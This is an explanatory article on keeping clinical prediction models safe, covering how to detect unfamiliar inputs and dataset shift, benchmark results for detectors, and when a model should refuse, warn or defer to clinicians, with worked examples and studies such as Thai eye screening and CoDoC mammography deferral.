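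Of the adjusted methods, checking for overly extreme predictions was consistently the most likely to detect a change. It needs neither weights nor randomisation, and Feng and colleagues judged the version using ordinary treatment data a reasonable choice for this model. However, it still assumes that the records capture the reasons for treatment. It also tests the model against a stricter standard than the other methods do, so an alarm may reflect an error that affects only a very small group or that was there from the start. Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected treated patients but slowed it when the change affected untreated patients, because ordinary care left more untreated patients to observe.

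In the 2022 simulations, regular retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients after a large shift. With retraining, a small shift triggered the alarm less than half the time, often because the updates had restored calibration before enough evidence had built up. When the researchers applied their method to real records from a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, the unchanged model triggered an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

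## Recognising a single input the model was not trained for

Outcome checks and drift tests assess a model across many patients, but a clinician has to decide whether to trust its prediction for a single patient. An out-of-distribution input is a case unlike those the model was trained on, such as a record with a mistyped laboratory value or a scan of the wrong body part. Tests on whole populations will usually miss such an input if the rest of the day's data look normal.

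Guan and colleagues define such a case as an input $x^*$ outside the support of the training distribution, which means that the training data could not have contained it:

$$x^*\notin\text{support}(P_0(X))$$

Drift has been called a "soft failure" because it usually builds up gradually, and a single strange input a "hard failure" because one extreme laboratory result can cause a harmful error at once. Defining a strange input as one that could not have appeared in the training data fits an impossible value better than most of the inputs that worry hospitals. A rare disease could have appeared in the training data but didn't, so in practice a detector has to measure how unusual a case is.

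### Why a strange input can get a confident prediction

Suppose a logistic model predicts a complication from blood potassium, and nearly all its training patients had values between 3 and 7:

$$\text{log-odds}=-4+0.8\,(\text{potassium}-4)$$

| Potassium entered | 0.4 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −6.9 | −4 | −1.6 | 0 | 24.8 |
| Predicted risk | 0.1% | 2% | 17% | 50% | almost 100% |

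Suppose a logistic regression model adds 0.8 to the log-odds of an outcome for each unit of an input. If a nurse types 40 instead of 4, a predicted risk of 2% becomes near certainty. The slope of 0.8 was estimated from patients with ordinary values, but the model applies it to any value, and the formula does not include the range of the training data. Typing 0.4 instead of 4 lowers the predicted risk to 0.1%, which could do more harm because staff are less likely to investigate a reassuring result.

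A model built from decision trees treats all values above its highest split on a variable alike. If the highest split on potassium is at 6.5, the model treats 40 exactly like 6.6. The predicted risk stays within the model's usual range, but nothing in the output shows that the input was impossible.

In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) trained three kinds of neural network on points in a plane and mapped their confidence. In two of them, as in the logistic model, confidence rose with distance from the training points. The third, a transformer, became more confident in some directions and less confident in others.

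A disease missing from the training data causes a similar problem, because a classifier must divide 100% of the probability among the diseases it knows and has no option for "none of these". *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* describes this risk in models that identify tumours from chemical marks on DNA, which can give a confident diagnosis even when the tumour type was not in the training data.

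### Hard cases and unfamiliar cases

A prediction can be uncertain because the case is hard or because it is unfamiliar. Suppose 1,000 past patients closely resembled a new one, and half of them died. A predicted risk of 50% is then about as good as the inputs allow, and more training data would hardly change it. If no past patient resembled the new one, the model might still output 50%, but the training data would not support that figure.

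Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, distinguish stochastic uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty. They argue that clinicians can use an inconclusive prediction based on good evidence, but should disregard one based on none.

A predicted probability reflects only stochastic uncertainty. At a potassium of 40 the probability is almost 100%, which implies that the case is easy, even though the training data contained nothing like it. A detector therefore needs a separate measure of how much training data lies near the case.

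### How detectors score a case

Most detectors give each case $x$ a novelty score $s(x)$ and flag it if the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$. The team can set $\lambda$ from the scores of ordinary cases. For example, setting it at the 99th percentile of those scores flags one ordinary case in 100.

Range, unit and missing-data checks need no such score. They examine raw values one at a time and flag any that are missing, in the wrong unit or outside fixed limits. Limits of 1 and 10 would catch the potassium of 40, and staff would know which value to correct. They would miss a 4 mistyped as 6, because 6 is a possible potassium value.

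Unit errors can also go undetected when two scales overlap. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, found that two Dutch hospitals recorded the same heart enzyme differently, one by mass and the other by activity. The researchers discarded the values and used only whether staff had measured the enzyme. Their software also filled in many missing values with the median, which looks like a normal measurement, so a check for missing data has to run before that step.

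The highest class probability uses only the model's output. If $z_c(x)$ is the model's raw score for class $c$, then

$$p_c(x)=\frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad s(x)=1-\max_c p_c(x)$$

The novelty score is 0.02 for a potassium of 4 and almost 0 for a potassium of 40, so this detector rates the typing error (40) as more familiar.

Energy scores use the size of the raw scores, which the probabilities discard:

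$$s(x)=-\log\sum_c e^{z_c(x)}$$

Raw scores of 6 and 2 give probabilities of 98% and 2%, and so do raw scores of 1 and −3. Their energies are −6.0 and −1.0, and the second case counts as stranger because its energy is higher. Energy therefore helps when an unfamiliar image produces weak scores for every class. In the potassium model, with a raw score of 0 for "no complication" and the log-odds as the raw score for "complication", the energy is −0.02 at a potassium of 4 and −24.8 at 40, so the typing error again looks more familiar than the normal value.

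The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the training cases. Let $h(x)$ be the case's features, which may be its raw inputs or the numbers inside a neural network just before the final prediction. With $\mu_c$ as the average features of training cases in class $c$ and $\Sigma$ as their covariance, which records how much the features vary and how they move together,

$$s(x)=\min_c\sqrt{(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)}$$

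On raw values, a potassium of 40 is about 70 standard deviations above the average if the average is 4.2 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The method can also catch combinations that range checks miss. Haemoglobin and haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells, usually rise and fall together. If their correlation is 0.9, a patient two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1. A patient two above on one and two below on the other has a distance of 8.9, even though each value is plausible alone. The method fails when the features don't represent what is unusual about a case.

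An ensemble consists of several models trained separately for the same task. If $p_m(x)$ is the prediction of model $m$ and $\bar p(x)$ the average of all $M$, their disagreement is

$$s(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(p_m(x)-\bar p(x)\big)^2}$$

Five models that predict 48%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 52% have a disagreement of 1.4 percentage points, which suggests a hard case. Predictions of 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% have the same average but a disagreement of 34 points, which suggests an unfamiliar input. The method relies on the models extrapolating differently. Five logistic models with potassium slopes between 0.7 and 0.9 would all predict a risk of almost 100% at a potassium of 40, so their disagreement would be close to zero.

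Lindenmeyer and colleagues compared ensembles with a network designed to become less certain the further an input is from its training data. Both predicted deaths in intensive care about equally well, with an AUROC of roughly 0.85, but the distance-aware network was better at identifying records the researchers had altered by inserting random values or swapping entries between patients. Real errors may not resemble these alterations.

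Density models estimate how likely each input is under the training distribution, without using the outcome. The score is $s(x)=-\log\hat p(x)$, where $\hat p$ is the estimated density. An autoencoder instead compresses a record into a few numbers and rebuilds it as $\hat x$. Its score is the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$, which should be large for unfamiliar records.

A density model can assign a higher probability density to a strange image than to a real one. Suppose real images have 1,000 pixels that vary independently around an average grey, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The most likely image is plain grey, because every pixel then has its most likely value. Real images almost never look like that, since their squared deviations from grey add up to about 1,000. A plain grey scan therefore has a density about $e^{500}$ times that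 of a typical image, so a rule that flags only low densities would miss it.

Real pixels are not independent, but smooth images with little detail can still get high densities for much the same reason. Flagging unusually high densities as well would catch the blank scan, but not a strange image with an ordinary density.

### Far and near cases

Far cases differ from the training data in almost every respect, such as an abdominal scan sent to a brain model. Near cases share most features with the training data. For example, a new scanner may change only an image's contrast, or a disease absent from the training data may alter one small area of otherwise normal tissue.

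Near cases are harder to detect because their scores overlap with those of ordinary cases. Suppose ordinary scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the detector flags scores above 1.64, which include 5% of ordinary cases. With the same spread, it would flag practically all far cases if their scores averaged 6, but only 26% of near cases if theirs averaged 1.

Irrelevant inputs make it harder to distinguish unusual patients from ordinary ones. With 100 independent inputs, each measured in standard deviations from its average, an ordinary patient's squared deviations add up to about 100, give or take 14. A patient who is normal except for one value three standard deviations from average has a total of about 108, which is within the ordinary range. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* (Lu and Ishwaran, 2026) therefore compares a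 patient with similar training patients only on the inputs that help predict the outcome. This also avoids flagging patients who are unusual in ways that do not affect the prediction. But if the method wrongly drops an input that matters, it cannot detect unusual values of that input.

Researchers define near and far differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) counts a disease left out of training as near and a different type of imaging as far. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) count CT scans as near for a model trained on MRI scans of the same brains, and put scans from new scanners in a separate group. Azizmalayeri and colleagues count intensive care patients from another database as far. A detection rate for "near" cases is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the test counted as near.

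### Intensive care records

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested 17 detectors that attach to a trained model and seven density-based models on two public databases of intensive care records, eICU (54,826 patients) and MIMIC-IV (18,180 patients). The underlying models used data from the first 48 hours of care to predict death in hospital. The AUROC here is the chance that a patient unlike those in the training data gets a higher novelty score than an ordinary patient. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate the unusual patients as more ordinary.

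The table gives AUROCs for models trained on MIMIC-IV. The first three detectors used a neural network called ResNet. The researchers trained the models only on patients from the cardiac unit for the test by unit, and only on patients over 70 for the test by age.

| Detector | Patients from eICU | Patients from other units | Patients aged 70 or under | One input multiplied by 10 | One input multiplied by 1,000 |
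|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.195 | 0.650 | 0.539 | 0.522 | 0.231 |
| Energy | 0.385 | 0.665 | 0.542 | 0.524 | 0.310 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.997 | 0.740 | 0.554 | 0.724 | 0.854 |
| Autoencoder | 0.998 | 0.794 | 0.568 | 0.764 | 0.866 |
| Flow (a density model) | 0.874 | 0.318 | 0.516 | 0.538 | 0.757 |

The multiplied inputs reproduce the potassium error. As the error grew, the Mahalanobis distance and the autoencoder detected it more often, while the highest class probability did worse. With a simpler network on eICU, the AUROC of the highest class probability fell to 0.142, which means the network was usually more confident on the multiplied inputs than on the unaltered ones. The transformer mostly avoided this reversal, with an AUROC of 0.713 for the largest errors in eICU.

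Even the best methods missed some inputs that were 1,000 times too large, perhaps partly because multiplying a zero leaves it unchanged. For errors of this kind, a range check needs fewer resources and is probably more reliable.

In the near tests, no method did much better than chance at recognising younger patients. The flow's AUROC of 0.318 means that it usually assigned a higher likelihood to patients from other units than to the cardiac patients it was trained on. But a 65-year-old may not be a difficult case for a model trained on people over 70, and the benchmark did not test whether predictions for these patients were worse.

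The inputs included how often staff took each measurement, so the detectors could have given patients from the other database high scores because of a hospital's recording habits rather than an unusual illness.

### Medical images

Later work on images found the same weakness in methods that rely on the model's output. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on 14 datasets built around three tasks: identifying dividing cells under a microscope, surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI.

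| Task and type of strange image | Mahalanobis distance | Highest class probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells: different scanner | 0.586 | 0.534 | 0.545 |
| Cells: other tumours, some from dogs | 0.632 | 0.559 | 0.569 |
| Cells: samples from other medical tests | 0.909 | 0.809 | 0.845 |
| Instruments: smoke in the image | 0.560 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Instruments: different instruments | 0.765 | 0.502 | 0.402 |
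| Instruments: bowel polyps or eye surgery | 0.515 | 0.325 | 0.343 |
| Brain: different scanner or MRI setting | 0.963 | 0.370 | 0.339 |
| Brain: strokes, tumours or CT scans | 0.962 | 0.535 | 0.494 |
| Brain: scans of the heart or abdomen | 1.000 | 0.785 | 0.697 |

Distance from the training images was the best of these three in every row, but its detection ranged from perfect to little better than chance. In the instrument videos, it detected bowel polyps and eye surgery less well than unfamiliar instruments, although a person would find the polyps and eye surgery far stranger. The distance depends on how much the images differ in the model's features, and a model trained to classify instruments may represent little else. The smoke result has a similar explanation, because smoke often appeared away from the instruments, where it may not have affected the prediction.

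The scores for class probability were low because the model assigned high probabilities to wrong labels. Its "grasper" label had an average probability of 79% on familiar images, but 94% on images from robotic surgery in pigs, where the model applied the label to unfamiliar instruments.

At a threshold that passed 95% of familiar images, the Mahalanobis distance detected 49% of near cases, averaged over the three tasks, while the highest class probability detected 8%. If a hospital processed 1,000 images a day and five were near cases, the distance method would catch two or three of them and also flag about 50 familiar images, so about one flag in 20 would be correct.

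One method did much better, with an average AUROC of 0.961 on near cases. It combines Mahalanobis distances from every layer of the network, including early layers that respond to colours and edges. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading, because the method separated cells almost perfectly when the scanner, institution and species had all changed, but much less well when only the type of cell differed. It therefore offers less protection than the average suggests against a disease the model was not trained on, when the images come from the hospital's own scanner. The researchers also tuned the detectors on strange images from the same datasets, but a hospital will not have examples of every problem in advance.

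Density models can detect some unfamiliar images well. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that its own flow-based method perfectly detected images very different from the training data. On images closer to the training data, its AUROC averaged 0.90, with 0.99 on one dataset and 0.78 on another.

### Whether the flagged cases were wrong

Detecting an unusual input is useful only if the model is more likely to be wrong about it. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) measured this, which neither of the two benchmarks above did, using a model that a Texas cancer centre uses to outline the liver on CT scans. Clinicians judged the outlines for 400 of the centre's own patients and 100 patients scanned at other sites, and decided by majority vote which had failed. The model failed on 13 of the 400 and five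 of the 100.

The researchers set each detector's threshold on another 400 patients. The model had five versions, each trained on a different part of the data, so they could also measure how closely the five outlines of each liver agreed.

| Detector | Failures caught, own patients | False alarms | Failures caught, other sites | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 7 of 13 | 20% | 2 of 5 | 48% |
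| Energy | 4 of 13 | 15% | 0 of 5 | 40% |
| Disagreement between the five versions' probabilities | 10 of 13 | 37% | 5 of 5 | 46% |
| Agreement between outlines, to within 2 mm | 13 of 13 | 12% | 5 of 5 | 23% |

Checking the agreement between outlines caught all 18 failures, but only about a fifth of the scans it flagged were failures, because failures were rare. With so few failures, the true detection rate could be as low as about 80%. The reported confidence interval of 100% to 100% misses this uncertainty because the resampling method used cannot allow for misses when the sample contains none.

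This evaluation comes closest to what a hospital needs, but it tested models that outline structures such as the liver. Five versions of such a model can differ at many points along the liver's edge, whereas a diagnostic model often outputs only one number to compare.

Confidence looks more useful for finding errors. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested whether a chest X-ray model's margin of confidence separated its errors from its correct decisions on three image collections. The AUROC was 0.61 to 0.69 among findings the model flagged, 47% to 64% of which were wrong, and 0.70 to 0.84 among findings it did not flag. Many of these errors may have been hard cases, for which low confidence is appropriate, so the result does not show that confidence would fall for an unfamiliar disease.

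For patient records, the evidence that models make more errors on unusual inputs is less direct. Tosaki, Uchino and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Reject Option Method for Dataset Shift Problem*, trained models on health check-ups in the Japanese city of Hirosaki and tested them in Wakayama Prefecture. The diabetes model's AUROC in Wakayama was 0.80. Using an autoencoder to remove the 31.1% of people with the most unusual records raised the AUROC among the rest to 0.90, about the same as in Hirosaki. For abnormal blood fats, removing 34% raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.76. The autoencoder did not help with high blood pressure, where ensembles did better, and energy scores did not improve the AUROC for any of the three conditions.

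The diabetes result suggests that the autoencoder removed many people the model would have ranked wrongly. Among people who developed diabetes, those removed had lower HbA1c, a measure of recent average blood sugar and the model's most important input, so their diabetes was probably harder to predict. But the gain is likely overstated, because the researchers used the outcomes to find the rejection rate with the highest AUROC, which a hospital could not do in live use.

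Dam and colleagues found a weaker link between how unusual a patient was and how well a model performed, using data from 44,837 patients in three Dutch hospitals. Their models predict death or return to intensive care within a week of discharge, and versions of them are in clinical use. An autoencoder scored how unusual each patient was. At the Amsterdam university hospital, models from the other two hospitals performed about equally well across most of the range of scores, but every model did worse for patients who scored above the 99th percentile.

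This supports a warning for the most unusual patients, but the estimate must be imprecise because one per cent of the roughly 3,000 Amsterdam test patients is only 30 people. At the average rate, about two of them would die or return. Some of the researchers worked for Pacmed, which sells the software.

### Familiar patients with changed risks

A detector that examines only the inputs can't recognise a pure concept shift, as Lu and Ishwaran point out. If a new drug lowers the risk at a given potassium value and no input records who received it, the novelty score stays the same. The detector correctly reports that the case is familiar, but the model's predicted risk is now too high.

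The Dutch hospitals are a less pure example. A model from OLVG, a teaching hospital that performs heart surgery, predicted an average risk of 4.7% for its own heart surgery patients, and 4.3% of them died or returned to intensive care. For heart surgery patients at the university hospital it predicted 8.5%, but the true rate was 2.2%. The higher predictions mean that the recorded inputs differed between the hospitals. But the university hospital's patients did better despite their higher predicted risk, so the relationship between inputs and outcome probably differed as well.

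Dam and colleagues suggest differences in surgical technique and in each hospital's discharge rules as possible reasons.

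## Refusing, warning or handing the case to a clinician

After a detector flags an unusual input, the system still has to handle the case. Challen and colleagues advised that a system in doubt should refuse to predict. They based this advice on Varshney's *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), which applied engineers' methods of preventing accidents to predictive models.

In engineering, a system "fails safe" if it causes no harm when it stops working as intended. Varshney's examples include electrical fuses and safety valves on boilers. A predictive model can fail safe by reporting that it has no reliable prediction, so that a person examines the case.

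The comparison with a fuse holds only if somebody examines the case. A blown fuse removes the danger by cutting the current, but a patient whom a sepsis model refuses to score is as ill as before. If the only sign of a refusal is that no alert appears, staff can't tell it from a low-risk score. A refusal therefore has to be visible, and a person or another method has to assess the patient.

| Response | What staff receive | When it suits | Main weakness |
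|---|---|---|---|
| Predict with a stated uncertainty | A range of risk, or several possible diagnoses | Hard cases of a familiar kind | The stated uncertainty may be wrong for unfamiliar cases |
| Predict with a warning | The usual prediction and a notice about the input | Unusual values that may not affect the prediction | Staff may follow the prediction and ignore the notice |
| Abstain | No prediction | Impossible values or missing key inputs | The patient may wait, or nobody may notice |
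| Defer | The case, for a clinician to judge | Cases that clinicians judge better than the model | Extra work for clinicians |
| Fall back on a simpler rule | A result based on fewer inputs | Faults in inputs that the rule does not use | The rule may be less accurate |

*Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* (2019), a paper on computer-controlled physical systems, lists a human operator and a traditional method without machine learning as possible backups. If laboratory results stopped arriving, a hospital could score patients with a rule that uses only vital signs. Staff can also rewrite a rule as soon as a drug safety alert appears, when, as Challen and colleagues point out, a model has no past data from which to learn the new practice. But the rule must not use the faulty input, and the hospital should test it on the kinds of patients the model refuses, who may be sicker than average.

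### When a refusal is worth its cost

Researchers have studied models that can refuse since 1970, according to Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. The basic rule compares the expected cost of answering with the cost of refusing. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer is right, $C_e$ the cost of an error and $C_r$ the cost of a refusal. If a correct answer costs nothing, the model should refuse when

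$$(1-p)\,C_e>C_r,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p<1-\frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If an error costs 20 times as much as a clinician's review, the model should refuse whenever its confidence is below 95%.

In medicine, a missed diagnosis and a false alarm rarely do equal harm. Challen and colleagues describe dermatologists who over-diagnose malignant moles because missing one is worse, and they want models to learn the same caution. Suppose a missed cancer counts as a loss of 100, a false alarm as 5 and a review as 1. For a patient with risk $r$, the expected loss is $100r$ for answering "no cancer" and $5(1-r)$ for answering "cancer". To minimise expected loss, the model should answer "no cancer" below a risk of 1%, "cancer" above 80%, and refer everyone in between. It would refer a patient with a 2% risk, even though the probability of no cancer is 98%.

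Drift can make this rule fail without any visible sign. If the model estimates a risk of 0.8% but the true risk has risen to 2%, the expected loss from answering is now 2 units, but the model still answers because it calculates a loss of 0.8. The loss from refusing can also change, because it includes clinicians' own mistakes and rises when they are short of time.

Confidence is a poor guide for rare combinations of inputs, so Varshney would always send these cases for manual examination. A hospital can do this with a filter that checks each input before the model runs. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter works with any model but can't use the model's output to find hard cases. A second check, based on the model's confidence, can find those. Developers can instead train a model to predict and refuse as one system, which may work better, but a hospital that has bought a finished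 model usually can't do this.

### The share answered and the errors among them

Raising the confidence a model needs before it answers usually lowers its error rate and leaves more cases for clinicians. With $c(x)$ as the model's confidence in case $x$ and $\tau$ as the threshold,

$$\text{coverage}=P\big(c(x)\ge\tau\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{error}=P\big(\text{wrong}\mid c(x)\ge\tau\big)$$

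Suppose a model's predictions have 99% confidence for 600 patients, 90% for 250, 75% for 100 and 60% for 50, and are correct at those rates. The last column compares each row with the one above, assuming clinicians judge the referred cases correctly.

| Refuse below | Patients answered | Errors among them | Extra reviews per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,000 | 76 (7.6%) | – |
| 70% | 950 | 56 (5.9%) | 2.5 |
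| 80% | 850 | 31 (3.6%) | 4 |
| 95% | 600 | 6 (1.0%) | 10 |

Each step requires more reviews for every error avoided. The last row has the lowest error rate, but clinicians have to review 400 patients. Hendrickx and colleagues describe another measure, which counts a case as a success if the model either answers correctly or refuses a case it would have got wrong. Never refusing is best here by that measure, with 924 successes compared with 664 in the last row. The measure treats an unnecessary review as being as bad as an error, which is seldom true in a hospital, so the choice of threshold still depends on how bad each is in practice.

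These figures also depend on which patients are in the test set. Hendrickx and colleagues say the test set must include examples of the cases the model is meant to refuse. A table built only from patients like those in the training data can't show how many errors the model would make on a new disease.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

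1. Set aside $n$ past cases with known outcomes that the model did not train on.
2. Give each case the score $s_i=1-p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the true outcome.
3. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the limit $q$, where $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ and $\alpha$ is the share of misses the hospital will accept.
4. For a new patient, list every outcome whose probability is at least $1-q$.

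Let $C(X)$ be the resulting set. The guarantee is

$$P\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee holds because, if the new patient comes from the same distribution as the past ones, the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$ scores. The chance that it is among the $k$ smallest is therefore at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

With 99 past cases and $\alpha=10\%$, the limit is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. A patient with probabilities of 85% for pneumonia, 10% for heart failure and 5% for a blood clot gets the single answer "pneumonia". If the probabilities are 45%, 35% and 20%, the set contains both pneumonia and heart failure, and the hospital could send the case to a clinician.

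The guarantee doesn't require a good model, because a poor one produces larger prediction sets. But it holds only on average across patients, so if every patient's set contained only "no disease", the sets would still meet a 95% guarantee for a disease that affects 2% of patients. Calculating a separate limit from patients who have the disease solves this. At 95%, that takes at least 19 such patients, and many more for a stable limit.

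Dataset shift breaks the guarantee because live patients' scores are no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among past patients' scores. Suppose the prediction sets contain the true outcome for 95% of ward patients and 70% of intensive-care patients. If 80% of patients are on wards, the sets contain the true outcome for 90% of patients overall. If intensive-care patients rise to 60% of the total, that figure falls to 80%, although the sets look the same as before.

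Weighting the past cases can correct for covariate shift. Each case gets the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{P_*(x)}{P_0(x)}$$

In the example, an intensive-care case would get a weight of 3 (0.6/0.2) and a ward case a weight of 0.5 (0.4/0.8). The team then recalculates the limit from the weighted scores. The correction depends on how accurately the team estimates the weights. If a new patient resembles none of the past cases, the set should contain every possible outcome, which amounts to refusing to predict.

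Weights can't correct a concept shift, because the inputs may not have changed. One remedy adjusts $\alpha$ each time an outcome arrives:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-m_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the true outcome and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ controls the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and $\gamma=0.01$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. This keeps the long-run share of misses near the target under any kind of shift, but label delay postpones every adjustment.

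### Why most warnings would be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false warnings when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. It flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. The share of false warnings is

$$\frac{495}{95+495}\approx 84\%$$

or about five in six. For half the warnings to be right at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99%. If each of the 590 warnings took a clinician two minutes, they would take nearly 20 hours.

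A correct warning may also not be useful, since the model may be right about an unfamiliar patient. Suppose it errs on 30% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones, whether or not they are flagged. About 53 of the 590 warnings would then accompany an error, or one in 11. The model would make about 525 errors in total, so about 90% of them would come without a warning, and clinicians would be mistaken to treat the absence of a warning as a sign of safety.

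Repeated scoring adds to the burden of false warnings. A model that scores each patient every 15 minutes makes 96 predictions a day, so a 5% false-alarm rate would mean nearly five false warnings per patient per day if the system tested each score separately. Showing one warning per problem and clearing it once someone has handled it would avoid most of the repetition. Staff may not tolerate a heavy load for long, as happened at the University of Michigan, where the hospital paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained.

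### Refused images in Thai eye clinics

The best-known account of refusal in routine care is *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020). The researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that used a Google model to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Nurses had previously sent photographs of patients' eyes to a specialist and waited up to ten weeks for a result. In principle, the model could give one in less than ten minutes.

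The developers designed the model to refuse poor-quality images to protect its accuracy. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model refused more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients whose images it refused had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing images, and were frustrated when the model refused a photograph in which they could see no sign of disease.

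Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and aimed to screen 60% of those patients each year. If the model refused a fifth of those screened, each specialist would receive about 2,700 extra patients a year.

During the study, the researchers ended automatic referrals for refused images and had specialists review the images together with the patients' records. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures. The change kept the protection that refusals provide, though it still used specialists' time.

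Accuracy figures can omit the effect of refusals on patients. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of the system at nine Thai primary care sites, which screened patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked every image as a safeguard. Specificity was about 95% for both. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred, but this figure combines disease, poor vision and unreadable images, so it doesn't show how many patients had to travel only because the model had refused.

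### Who gets refused

A single quality or confidence threshold can lead a model to refuse some groups of patients much more often than others. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports that people whose eye-screening photographs were unreadable had an average age of 72 and were older than those with readable ones. The screening in this analysis did not use AI.

The Scottish programme used a slit lamp, a microscope for viewing the eye, to examine people whose photographs were unreadable. The central database lacked most of those results but recorded the results of the next screening. Of 3,567 people whose first photographs were unreadable, 61.6% had no retinopathy the next time, 10.0% had some and 28.4% again had unreadable images. The Thai nurses may therefore have been right that many referrals were unnecessary. But treating every unreadable image as healthy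 would be unsafe, because at least one patient in ten might have had the disease.

Refusals also depend on where patients receive care. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reported a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were unreadable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. Trained photographers took the pictures in the specialist clinics and medical assistants took them in primary care. A model that refused every unreadable image would refuse primary care patients about three times as often as specialist clinic patients, although screening in primary care is meant to reach people who can't easily see a specialist.

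Refusals for missing data could create a similar problem on hospital wards. Staff are most likely to enter data late when they are busiest, so the model would hand over the most cases when clinicians had the least time for them. A hospital can count refusals by age, ward and clinic without waiting for outcomes. If one group has a high refusal rate, better photographs or faster data entry may help more than a lower threshold, which would replace refusals with unreliable predictions. A sharp rise in refusals among all patients suggests a fault in the data feed or a model that no longer fits the hospital.

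### Learning when to defer

A model should defer to a clinician only if the clinician is more likely to be right about that case. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues developed CoDoC, a system that learns when to defer, and described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in 2023. CoDoC uses the confidence score from an existing diagnostic model to decide whether to accept the model's answer or send the image to clinicians, who read it without the model's help. It doesn't change the diagnostic model, so it can work with commercial products.

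CoDoC learns from past cases for which it has the model's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. Suppose one band of scores contains 10% of all cancers and 4% of all healthy women, and the model classifies every woman in the band as positive. Clinicians would find 80% of those cancers and clear 70% of those healthy women. Deferring the whole band would lower overall sensitivity by 2 percentage points and raise specificity by 2.8, so CoDoC would defer if it gave both measures equal weight. If missed cancers counted twice as much, it would accept the model's answers. CoDoC also smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, because a rule fitted too closely to a few hundred cancers may not work on new patients.

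The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. As standard practice there, two readers examine each mammogram, with a third opinion if needed.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Standard double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% |
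| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With deferral to double reading, CoDoC slightly improved both measures and saved 1.4 human readings per woman, about two-thirds of the total. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 20%.

They also say that deferring to a single reader was more accurate than standard double reading while using 15% of one reader's workload. This overstates the result, because sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower, which means missing about 13 more of the 414 cancers. Whether deferral is better depends on how a screening programme weighs missed cancers against unnecessary recalls.

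In a test on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial models. For the other two, the researchers showed that no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have made a significant improvement.

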